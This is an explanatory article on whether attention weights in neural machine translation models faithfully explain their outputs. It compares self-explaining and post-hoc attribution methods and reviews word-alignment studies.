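# Importance weights over latent features: do self-explaining neural networks such as attention-based translation models explain their own outputs?

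## How does a translation model attach weights to its hidden states?

An attention weight is a number that a neural network computes while making a prediction, and it determines how much of one internal vector goes into the next step of the calculation. Translation models made attention weights well known. For each output word, the model computes one weight for every position in the source sentence, and these weights add up to one. Many people read them as an explanation that the model produces along with its prediction, in which a larger weight on a source word means that the word mattered more. If they are right, the network explains its own output, but judging that requires some knowledge of what the weights do inside the model.

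### From the source sentence to the next word

A neural translation model is one large network that turns a source sentence directly into a target sentence. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes how such models displaced the statistical systems, built mainly on counts, that had dominated research for decades. In the design that prevailed, the encoder-decoder model, an encoder reads the source tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each position. These vectors are the hidden states. The decoder then generates the translation from them, one token at a time.

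At every step the decoder has two things to work from. One is the set of hidden states. The other is the target prefix, the part of the translation already on the page. The decoder condenses what it has processed so far into a vector of its own, the decoder state, and from there the network computes a probability for every token in the target vocabulary. In symbols, with $x$ for the source sentence and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the translation:

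$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

The software picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the decoder again, repeating until the decoder produces an end mark. In practice it often keeps several candidate translations at once, a procedure called beam search. The prefix can strongly influence which token the decoder predicts next. After "New", a decoder may well give "York" a high probability with little influence from the source.

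Hidden states count as latent features because nobody has named what they encode. By contrast, if a model predicts heart disease from age and blood pressure, a doctor can say what each input means. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) presents a translation model in which each hidden state consists of 2,000 numbers, half from a network that processes the sentence left to right and half from one that processes it right to left. Training adjusts the parameters that produce these numbers to make correct translations more probable, and what the numbers encode is a by-product.

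Each hidden state sits at the position of a particular word, but that position is a poor guide to what the state contains. Bahdanau and colleagues describe each hidden state as holding information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position. This blending is called context mixing.

### The problem that attention solved

Earlier encoder-decoder models made much less use of the individual hidden states. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and updates a running state, compresses the source sentence into a single vector of fixed size, whatever the sentence's length. A second recurrent network then generates the whole translation from that vector.

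Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was why translations got worse as sentences got longer. To test the idea, they trained an older model and an attention model on the same English-to-French data and compared them by BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation (higher is better). With training sentences of up to 50 words, the older model scored 17.82 and the attention model 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still above the older model. The older model's scores fell steeply with sentence length, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline at 50 words or more.

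One test sentence concerns a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The older model translated the first half correctly, but its French for the quoted phrase meant "based on his state of health". The attention model translated the sentence in full.

All this is evidence that attention helps a model translate, but it doesn't bear on whether the weights explain the model's output. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the weights to get around the fixed-length vector. Explanation was a secondary benefit, which they noticed when they found that the weights could be plotted.

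### Score, softmax, weighted sum

Their method keeps all the hidden states and builds a fresh summary of them for each output token, in a calculation with three steps. Let $h_j$ be the hidden state at source position $j$, and let $s_{i-1}$ be the decoder state just before the model writes its $i$-th token. A small network first compares the two and returns a score:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

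The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $v$ are learned parameters, and $\tanh$ squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The softmax function then converts the scores for all positions into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Finally the model multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the context vector for this step:

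$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The decoder uses the context vector $c_i$ to compute its new state $s_i$. The next-token probabilities depend on $c_i$, $s_i$ and the previous token $y_{i-1}$, so the weighted sum is only one of the inputs.

Two features of these formulas matter when using the weights as an explanation. First, the scoring network is trained with the rest of the model only to improve translation, with no target values for the weights. Second, the formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ does not include the token $y_i$. The model computes the weights before a word is selected and uses the same weights to compute the probability of every candidate. A row of weights therefore belongs to a position in the output, regardless of which word fills it.

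Suppose a model is translating the German "Katze schläft" ("cat sleeps") and is about to write "cat". The encoder receives the two words plus an end mark. The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Source position | Score | Exponential of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katze | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.3 |
| schläft | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| end mark | 1.79 | 5.99 | 0.6 |

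The exponentials add up to 9.99, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The context vector is then

$$c = 0.3\,h_{\text{Katze}} + 0.1\,h_{\text{schläft}} + 0.6\,h_{\text{end}}$$

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. A position that scores 0.69 higher than another gets twice its weight, which is why the end mark has twice the weight of "Katze". The word "schläft" has a score of 0 but still gets a tenth of the total weight, because an exponential is never zero. Since the total is fixed, a position can gain weight only if others lose some.

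Researchers do have to deal with heavy weights on end marks. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) normalise the weights they study, partly to reduce the effect of "attention sinks", which are first or last tokens that draw a lot of attention.

### Queries, keys, values and many heads

Most current encoder-decoder models follow the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. It replaces recurrent networks with attention. In each encoder layer, every position draws on all positions of the layer below (self-attention), and the original model has six such layers, so context can mix repeatedly. The decoder applies self-attention to the target prefix. It also uses cross-attention to draw on the encoder's hidden states, and the cross-attention weights are the successors of Bahdanau's.

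Cross-attention splits the work among three kinds of vector. The decoder's current state, multiplied by a learned matrix, gives a query. Each hidden state, multiplied by two other learned matrices, gives a key and a value vector. The score for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key (multiply matching entries, then add). From there the procedure is familiar, except that the weights now multiply the value vectors:

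$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in the original model. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, so the division scales them down. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. Stahlberg points out that in Bahdanau's model the hidden state itself serves as both key and value.

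Each cross-attention layer in the Transformer has eight heads, which are parallel copies of this operation with their own learned matrices. The model joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds the product to a decoder vector that already contains information from the target prefix. With eight heads in each of six decoder layers, the model computes 48 rows of weights for every output token, and the row 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 from the toy example would be one of them.

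Stahlberg remarks that when a model has several attention heads, there is no obvious way to derive a single weight matrix, and that such models tend to be harder to interpret. A common remedy, which Papi and colleagues also use, is to average the weights over a chosen set of heads and layers. The average can hide differences between heads. If one head gives three source positions weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, 0.075 and 0.425, which matches neither head.

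### Where cross-attention survives

Most of the best-known large language models have no cross-attention of this kind. They are decoder-only, meaning that a single module processes the input and output as one sequence, and its self-attention covers both. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general purposes, though the older design can still be useful where input and output are clearly separate. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the shift more to the success of the GPT models than to any lack of capability in the older architecture. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoder models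 did about as well on the test tasks and ran more efficiently.

Translation systems use both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. According to *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026), the widely used Hugging Face software still defaults to encoder-decoder models for translating and summarising. But Gowda, Gaido and colleagues built the main track of their 2026 competition on compact translation systems around Gemma 3 12B, a large language model from a decoder-only family (*Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*).

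Cross-attention has persisted most in speech models. Canary-1B-v2 (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025, *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*) pairs an encoder with a Transformer decoder to transcribe and translate speech in 25 European languages. Some competing systems instead attach a speech encoder to a large language model, and *MDM-ASR* (2026) compares its own system with both kinds.

Engineers also use the weights in practical systems. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) adapts Canary to translate while someone is still talking, and uses cross-attention to decide how much of a draft translation is safe to release. If a token's attention falls too close to the newest audio, the system holds back what follows. Papi and colleagues list other uses, including timestamps and speaker identification, and observe that all of them rest on the assumption that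 cross-attention reliably indicates which parts of the input the model is using.

### A larger weight, a more important word

Bahdanau and colleagues made this assumption when they introduced the method. They wrote that the weight "reflects the importance of the annotation", where "annotation" is their term for a hidden state. They also plotted the weights, and took the plots to show which source positions were more important for the word being generated. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, still describes the weights as reflecting the "relevance or importance of each input position".

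The move from hidden states to source positions is easy to miss, and it turns one claim into two. The first is that a larger weight means a hidden state that mattered more to the prediction. The second is that a hidden state can stand in for the word at its position. In the toy example, both together imply that the end mark was twice as important as "Katze" for writing "cat". Perhaps context mixing had already carried the meaning of "Katze" into the end mark's hidden state. Or perhaps the end mark contributed next to nothing and "cat" came from somewhere else in the network. The three weights are compatible with either story. (Whether weights at least pick out the word under translation, the problem of word alignment, is a separate matter again.)

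In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have one without the other. They illustrate this with an imaginary system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, trust the correct outputs more often, and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system arrived at any of its outputs.

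By these definitions, the toy weights look implausible, since hardly anyone would expect an end mark to account for "cat", but they might still be faithful. A row with 0.9 on "Katze" would look much more plausible and could still misdescribe the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

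## How does a self-explaining model differ from one that is explained afterwards?

A translation model's attention weights are available as soon as it makes a prediction, because it computes them in the process. Other explanations take extra work afterwards, such as deleting words from the source and running the model again. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) used this difference to sort 50 papers from the main conferences in the field. They call an approach self-explaining if it generates the explanation at the same time as the prediction, from information that the model emits while making it, and post-hoc if it needs an additional operation afterwards. They also distinguish explanations of a single prediction (local) from explanations of the model's predictive process as a whole (global).

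| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 35 papers | 11 papers |
| Global | 1 paper | 3 papers |

Danilevsky and colleagues use attention as their example of a local self-explaining approach. A decision tree is globally self-explaining, since anyone can follow its branches for any input. The global row is nearly empty mostly because they were looking for work that justifies individual predictions, and they gave each paper one label even if it fitted several. The table records what researchers were doing up to 2020, so the 35 papers labelled local self-explaining are not evidence that built-in explanations work. Danilevsky and colleagues considered it an open question whether attention explains a model's predictions.

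In 22 of those 35 papers, the explanation consists of importance scores for features, which may be words, hand-designed features, or latent features.

### Weights over concepts without names

The survey's example for latent features is ITransF, a model introduced in *An Interpretable Knowledge Transfer Model for Knowledge Base Completion* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2017). It predicts missing facts in databases that store facts as triples, such as (Steve Jobs, FounderOf, Apple). An older model of this family, STransE, represents people, things and relations as vectors. It transforms the first and last members of a triple with two matrices specific to the relation, then checks whether the transformed first vector plus the relation vector is close to the transformed last vector. STransE handles rare relations poorly because the training data contain few facts from which to learn their matrices.

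ITransF keeps a common stock of matrices $D_1, \dots, D_m$ and lets each relation $r$ mix its own from them:

$$f_r(h,t) = \Big\| \sum_i \alpha^{H}_{r,i} D_i\, h + r - \sum_i \alpha^{T}_{r,i} D_i\, t \Big\|$$

Here $h$ and $t$ are the vectors for the first and last members of the triple, and a low value means the fact is plausible. The attention weights $\alpha$ are non-negative and sum to one, as in a translation model, but training forces most of them to be exactly zero. On a dataset with 1,345 relations, Xie and colleagues used 300 shared matrices, whereas STransE uses two per relation. The correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions 81.0% of the time, against 79.7% for STransE. For the rarest relations in a second dataset, the figure rose from 74.4% to 92.0%.

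Xie and colleagues call the shared matrices concepts, but they did not assign a meaning to any of them. A reader has to guess what each one means from the relations that use it. "Won award for" and "was nominated for" draw on the same concepts in different proportions, and a symmetric relation such as "similar to" has identical weights on both sides. These sensible patterns make the weights plausible, but Xie and colleagues present them only as intuitive examples and did not test the weights for faithfulness.

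A weight of zero does guarantee that a matrix plays no part in that side of the calculation, though, whereas an ordinary softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero. It is also a little odd to count the model as local, because its weights are learned once per relation. Every fact about founders therefore gets the same explanation, while a translation model computes new weights for each output token.

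### Gradients, removal and a local stand-in

Post-hoc methods start from a trained model and a score $f(x)$ that it assigned to an output, such as the probability of "cat" as the next word. Three of these methods recur throughout the literature on attention.

Gradient times input relies on calculus. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, put the idea behind gradients simply: if a small change in an input causes a big change in the output, that input is important. After the model has computed the score, the software works backwards through the network and finds the slope of $f$ with respect to every number in the input. It then multiplies each slope by the number itself and adds up the products for each word:

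$$g_j = \sum_k x_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jk}}$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the $k$-th number in the vector for word $j$. The result estimates how far the score would fall if that word's vector shrank to zero, on the assumption that the slope stays the same all the way down.

Removal avoids that assumption by actually deleting or masking word $j$, running the model again, and recording the fall in the score. For a translation model, one would keep the target prefix fixed so that the decoder still scores "cat" at the same point in the sentence. The drawback is that a sentence with a word deleted or masked may look unlike anything in the training data, so some of the fall may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of the word.

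LIME, a method from 2016, removes many random combinations of words from an input and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a simple surrogate model, usually a linear one, that predicts the original model's scores from which words are present. The surrogate's coefficients serve as importance scores, which are valid only for inputs similar to the original.

If $f$ were a weighted sum of its inputs, and removal meant setting an input to zero, all three methods would give the same scores. Neural networks are not like that. Take an invented classifier that gives a film review a score of 1 if it contains "excellent" or "superb" and 0 if it contains neither:

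$$f = \min(1,\; z_1 + z_2)$$

with $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal to 1 when the respective word is present. Now take a review with both words. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either input does nothing and gradient times input is zero for both. Removal also gives zero for both, since the remaining word is enough by itself. LIME would try all four combinations, which score 1, 1, 1 and 0. A linear fit that counts them equally gives each word 0.5. If the fit gives more weight to versions close to the original review, as LIME normally does, both numbers shrink towards zero.

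Each of these answers is calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such disagreements to choices that usually go unreported, including what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, and which neighbourhood counts as local. Most additive methods try to divide up the difference between the scores for the actual input and the reference. A method is called complete if its parts add up to that difference. In the example, with an empty review as the reference, the difference is 1, so the two values of 0.5 meet this condition but the zeros don't. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to state them next to the heat map.

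Their survey also uses "attribution" as specialists now do, to mean breaking down a single prediction into contributions from its features after the model has made it. The survey doesn't cover inherently interpretable models.

### Explaining a translator from the outside

LIME assumes an input of fixed size and a single prediction to explain, but in translation both the input and the output have many words. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) extends the approach to this case with a method called SOCRAT.

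The method begins by generating variants of the source sentence. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, compresses the sentence into a vector, adds some noise and writes a sentence back out. From "Students said they looked forward to his class" it produced "Some students said they really went to his class", and also "What having they: visit to his language?". The system under study then translates all the variants. For each word $y_j$ of the original translation, SOCRAT fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the word turns up in a variant's translation:

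$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^\top \phi(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a variant and $\tilde{y}$ its translation. The vector $\phi(\tilde{x})$ marks with ones and zeros which of the original source words remain in the variant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The coefficients $\theta_j$ estimate, with some uncertainty, how strongly each source word affects the appearance of $y_j$. An optimiser then divides these dependencies into groups of related source and target words, taking the uncertainty into account.

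Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied SOCRAT to three English-to-German translators: Microsoft's commercial Azure service, a neural model of their own and a native German speaker. They used 100 variants of each sentence. SOCRAT needs only translations, so it could be applied to the human as well. For the neural model, they could also compare the explanations with the attention weights, and in the example they show, the groupings agreed overall. They claim that the explanations closely resemble attention scores, but the comparison was only qualitative, so it is weak evidence either way.

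The planted-bias experiment is much more informative. It used about 6,000 French sentences in the informal register, with "However" added to the start of their English versions, and trained a translator on these mixed with a million ordinary pairs. Given "However, you might think this is good", the translator addressed the reader with the informal "tu". SOCRAT found a strong link between "However" and "tu", and so did the attention weights. Deleting "However" from the source switched the French to the formal register, which confirmed that the planted word was the cause. The experiment tested only one artificial bias in one model, but in this case attention pointed to the right word.

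However, SOCRAT and the attention weights explain slightly different things. SOCRAT lets the whole translation vary. If changing a source word makes "New" disappear and "York" disappears with it, SOCRAT attributes both words to that source word. An attention row describes a single decoding step, with the preceding output words fixed.

### Access, cost and grounds for trust

| Method | Extra work after the prediction | Access needed |
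|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Selecting or averaging heads | The model's internal values |
| Gradient times input | One backward pass for each score to explain | The model's internals, and a differentiable model |
| Removal | One new run for each word removed | The score of a chosen output for any input |
| LIME | Many new runs and a fitted surrogate | The score of a chosen output for any input |
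| SOCRAT | 100 translations, a regression for each output word, a partition | Translations only |

Attention weights take by far the least computation to obtain, but a customer of a commercial translation service normally sees only the translation and cannot read them. SOCRAT would still work, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it to show that Azure linked stereotype-prone English words such as "doctor" and "charming" to the gender of French ones.

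A built-in explanation usually takes more work at the start, when someone has to design and train a suitable model. Madsen and colleagues observe that companies often lack the expertise for that and use a ready-made model instead. Post-hoc methods can be applied to such models, and Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) note in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that these methods generally don't affect the model's performance. Attention in translation models is unusual because it adds little work for the sake of explanation, since engineers wanted it for the translations anyway.

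The grounds for calling each kind of explanation faithful are harder to compare. A built-in explanation relies on the architecture, since its numbers were used in the computation and so must carry some information about it. A post-hoc method can define precisely what it measures. A gradient, for example, is the slope of the model's output at a given input. As the film review shows, that definition doesn't settle whether the quantity should be called "importance".

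The distinction between the two kinds is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Danilevsky and colleagues list gradient saliency and input perturbation among the operations behind both local post-hoc and local self-explaining explanations. One reason may be that in most of the papers they reviewed, the same network makes the prediction and supplies the explanation. But computing a gradient takes an extra backward pass, so by their definition gradient saliency should be post-hoc. Attention also needs some processing after the prediction when someone has to decide which heads to average.

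### Two senses of "self-explaining"

Requiring the explanation to appear together with the prediction is a weak requirement. An engineer could add a second softmax to a translation model and only store and plot its weights. These weights would come from the model itself, appear with each prediction and add up to one. They would pass as a self-explanation in the broad sense, even though deleting them would not change any translation.

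Real attention weights are better off than that, because they do multiply something. How much better off is easiest to see from a formula that Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, use to bring several designs together:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, x_i + \phi_0$$

A self-explaining model's output is a sum of features $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight that may depend on the input, plus a constant. In attention, the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. In SENN, a network that is self-explaining in the strict sense, the weights must instead stay close to the gradient of the output, which they do if they change slowly as the input changes.

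The attention requirement concerns only the weights, so the row 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 satisfies it whatever the decoder does next. SENN's requirement ties the weights to how the output behaves. In a translation model, the formula also describes only the context vector, not the output. Such a model is self-explaining only in the broad sense, and much confusion comes from readers taking the term in its strict sense.

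Ji and colleagues add that even a separate structure for explicit contributions does not guarantee meaningful ones. Without further constraints, the values inside it may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions between features. (Madsen and colleagues use "self-explaining" in yet another way, for language models that write out a justification in words. Those justifications come from a black box as well, and in 2024 they knew of no way to make them faithful.)

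### The case for building explanations in

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for preferring models that need no separate explainer. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which 10% is wrong has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

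Rudin also argues that a surrogate can agree with a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can imitate COMPAS fairly well by using race even if COMPAS never does. She also points to a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors.

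The 90% argument works best against surrogates such as LIME, because Rudin takes an explanation to be a second model that copies the first. A gradient is a true but partial fact about the original model, not a copy of it, and Rudin objects to partial facts for a different reason. She shows heat maps of the parts of a picture that an image classifier used as evidence for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps are almost the same. She concludes that knowing which parts of an image a network uses does not tell anyone how it uses them.

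That objection applies more strongly to attention weights than to gradients. In a translation model, all candidate words share one row of attention weights, so "cat" and "dog" get the same row, whereas their gradients can differ.

Rudin's case for interpretable models therefore does not extend to attention just because attention is also "built in". She means models whose form is constrained so that people can use or check them, and her examples have few features with plain meanings. One consists of three rules about age and prior crimes, whereas attention computes a weighted sum of vectors, each with 2,000 unnamed numbers, in the middle of a large network.

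Rudin holds that inherently interpretable models provide faithful explanations of themselves. Madsen and colleagues respond with a warning from Jacovi and Goldberg that a designer's claim that a model is interpretable needs questioning like any other claim. Often only one part of the network is transparent. For example, some networks answer a question by chaining modules with names such as "find" and "filter". The chain is readable, but each module is a black box, and little ensures that it does what its name suggests. Their other example is attention. They accept that attention weights explain the importance of each intermediate vector, since the operation is a weighted sum, but not that the weights explain the importance of words, because the encoder mixes context into each vector. Even the claim about intermediate vectors is generous, because the network does a lot of further processing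 on the sum.

They are equally critical of post-hoc methods, whose history they describe as a cycle of proposals and debunkings. They advise starting with a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness that applies to every explanation of the same type, whatever its source. For importance scores, they discuss erasure, which checks whether the prediction changes a lot when a supposedly important word is deleted. Erasure has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as removal, so they favour training models on incomplete sentences from the start to make the test fair.

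## Do the weights show which source word is being translated?

Word alignment pairs source words with the target words that translate them. Bilingual people can do this by hand, so researchers can compare a model's attention weights with human alignments. If the largest weight falls on "Katze" when the model produces "cat", the weights match the human alignment. Most studies of how often this happens date from 2017 to 2019 and cover recurrent models and early Transformers, which are small by current standards.

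Statistical translation systems depended on alignment. Stahlberg explains that a phrase-based system produces each target phrase from one particular source phrase, so the alignment comes with the translation and can explain it. Neural models have no such links, and Stahlberg calls it tempting to read their attention weights the same way. Alignments also have practical uses. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) mentions compiling bilingual dictionaries and carrying hyperlinks or formatting over from a web page to its translation. According to the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), another major use is transferring linguistic annotations from one language to another.

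### Scoring an alignment

Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as a set of pairs of positions. For a source sentence of $J$ words and a translation of $I$ words,

$$A \subseteq \{(j,i) : j = 1,\dots,J;\; i = 1,\dots,I\}$$

so a word may have one link, several or none. They warn that people often find it hard to say which words correspond, particularly in idioms, in free translations and where a function word has no counterpart. Annotators can therefore mark a link as sure or as merely possible. The usual score is the alignment error rate (AER), which the same two researchers introduced in 2000:

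$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of links being tested, $S$ is the set of sure links, and $P$ is the set of possible links, which includes the sure ones. The bars denote the number of links in a set. A perfect alignment scores 0 and one with no correct links scores 1. To turn attention weights into links, researchers usually link each target word to the source word with the largest weight and ignore the other weights.

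Take "European Economic Area" and its French translation, "zone économique européenne". The sure links join "zone" to "Area", "économique" to "Economic" and "européenne" to "European". An aligner that simply paired the words in order would get only the middle link right:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{1 + 1}{3 + 3} \approx 0.67$$

(NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, illustrates its AER function with a case that has the same counts.)

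Possible links make the score more lenient, since they can lower the AER without any change in the weights. Suppose a model translates "the man" as "l'homme" and puts its largest weight on "man" for both French words. With sure links from "the" to "l'" and from "man" to "homme", the AER is 0.5. If the annotators had also marked "man" and "l'" as a possible link, it would be 1 − (1 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 0.25.

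### The heat maps of 2014

Bahdanau and colleagues published four grids of their model's weights, with the English source words along one side and the words of the French translation along the other. The brightness of each cell shows a weight, from black for 0 to white for 1. Three of the grids are for sentences they picked at random from the test sentences that had 10 to 20 words and no unknown words.

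Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal because English and French have broadly similar word order. "European Economic Area" is an exception. For "zone", the bright cell skips two English words to "Area", then moves back one word for each of the next two French words. The model learned this reversed order from translations alone, and anyone who knew some French could see that it was right. People understandably thought such pictures showed the model's reasons.

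"The man" is a harder case. French has several words for "the", and the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows. Bahdanau and colleagues report that the weights for "l'" covered both "the" and "man", and they count this as an advantage over a strict alignment, which would link "l'" to "the" alone. That is a reasonable claim about translation. But if both agreement with word alignment and helpful-looking disagreement support the importance reading, hardly any picture could count against it, and four grids without a score could not settle the question.

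### One position off

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) used fast-align, a statistical alignment program, to align the inputs and outputs of recurrent translation models from the University of Edinburgh. They then measured how often the largest weight fell on the source word that fast-align had matched to the output word, and how much of the total weight that source word received.

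| Direction | Largest weight on the aligned word | Share of weight on the aligned word |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In the German-to-English sentence that Koehn and Knowles show, the weights are all one position away from the aligned word, although the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation for this. They thought this direction was an outlier, but they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. Fast-align makes mistakes, so even ideal weights would not score 100%, but those mistakes can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points between two directions of the same language pair.

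*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) speculates that the encoder may pass the relevant information to a neighbouring hidden state. If so, the weight could be on the vector the decoder needed, and only the word labelling that vector in the plot would be wrong.

### Verbs and ambiguous nouns

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared the attention weights of two recurrent German-to-English models with human alignments of 508 sentences. The model that fed the result of each attention step into the next had an alignment error rate of 0.37 (lower is better), while the model without this feedback had 0.60. GIZA++, an older statistical aligner, had 0.31. How well the weights match the human alignments also depends on the kind of word.

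In the better model, 68% of the weight for a noun went to the aligned word, compared with 49% for a verb and 45% for a pronoun. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average. When it generated a verb, the weight not on the aligned word went to adverbs (16%), punctuation (14%), and auxiliaries, objects and subjects (9% each), among others. Ghader and Monz conclude that a model needs this additional information to translate verbs, and would lose it if the weights were forced to follow an alignment.

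Their results show that a model can predict a verb well without concentrating on the aligned word. They did not test whether the weight on subjects and objects is what helped, which would require removing that weight and measuring the effect. Verbs may also be easier to guess from the target prefix. It is also unclear what a punctuation mark contributes to predicting a verb, unless its hidden state contains information from neighbouring words.

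Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) found in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* that models put less weight on context when translating ambiguous nouns. They had expected more. The German "Schlange", for example, can mean a snake or a line of people, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. If the weights gather context where a word needs it, the effect should be clearest for such nouns. The table gives the average weight on the word being translated, from German to English.

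| Model | Ambiguous nouns | All nouns | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

(For the Transformer, Tang and colleagues took the highest weight from any head in each layer and averaged over layers, so its numbers are not comparable with the recurrent model's. The comparison across each row is the one that matters.)

The recurrent model translated about 80% of the ambiguous nouns correctly and the Transformer about 86%, after a manual check of doubtful cases. In one sentence the recurrent model correctly translated "Stelle" as "job" rather than "place", while putting very little weight on "Leuten" ("people"), one of the words that determine the meaning. Tang and colleagues infer that the encoder had already mixed the necessary context into the noun's own hidden state. They did not test this by removing the context, and some of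 the information could have come from the English words already written. Either way, these weights agree well with word alignment but leave out the words that decided between the two meanings.

### Better alignments from the same models

Post-hoc methods can also produce alignments, and they don't need the weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, used a form of removal, replacing the vector of one source word with zeros to see how far the probability of the target word fell:

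$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the prefix and $x_{(j,0)}$ the source sentence with word $j$ blanked out. Each target word gets a link to the source word with the largest $R$. On German to English, this gave an AER of 42.8% for a six-layer Transformer. The weights of its best layer gave 54.0%, and those of its top layer 94.0%. For comparison, Li and colleagues ignored the model altogether and linked words by how strongly they were associated in the training sentences. That crude method scored 53.0%, slightly better than the best layer of attention. (On Chinese to English, the best layer did beat it, by 45.2% to 65.7%.)

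They then applied the same measure to the target prefix, blanking out one earlier target word at a time. For about 30% of the target words, the most influential single word was in the prefix rather than the source. The removal method aligned these words badly, with an AER of 65.2% on German to English, against 33.9% for the rest. Fast-align also aligned them less accurately, so some of them must be hard to align by any method. But the finding is a particular problem for cross-attention, because each row of its weights always sums to one over the source sentence, even when the most influential word is in the prefix.

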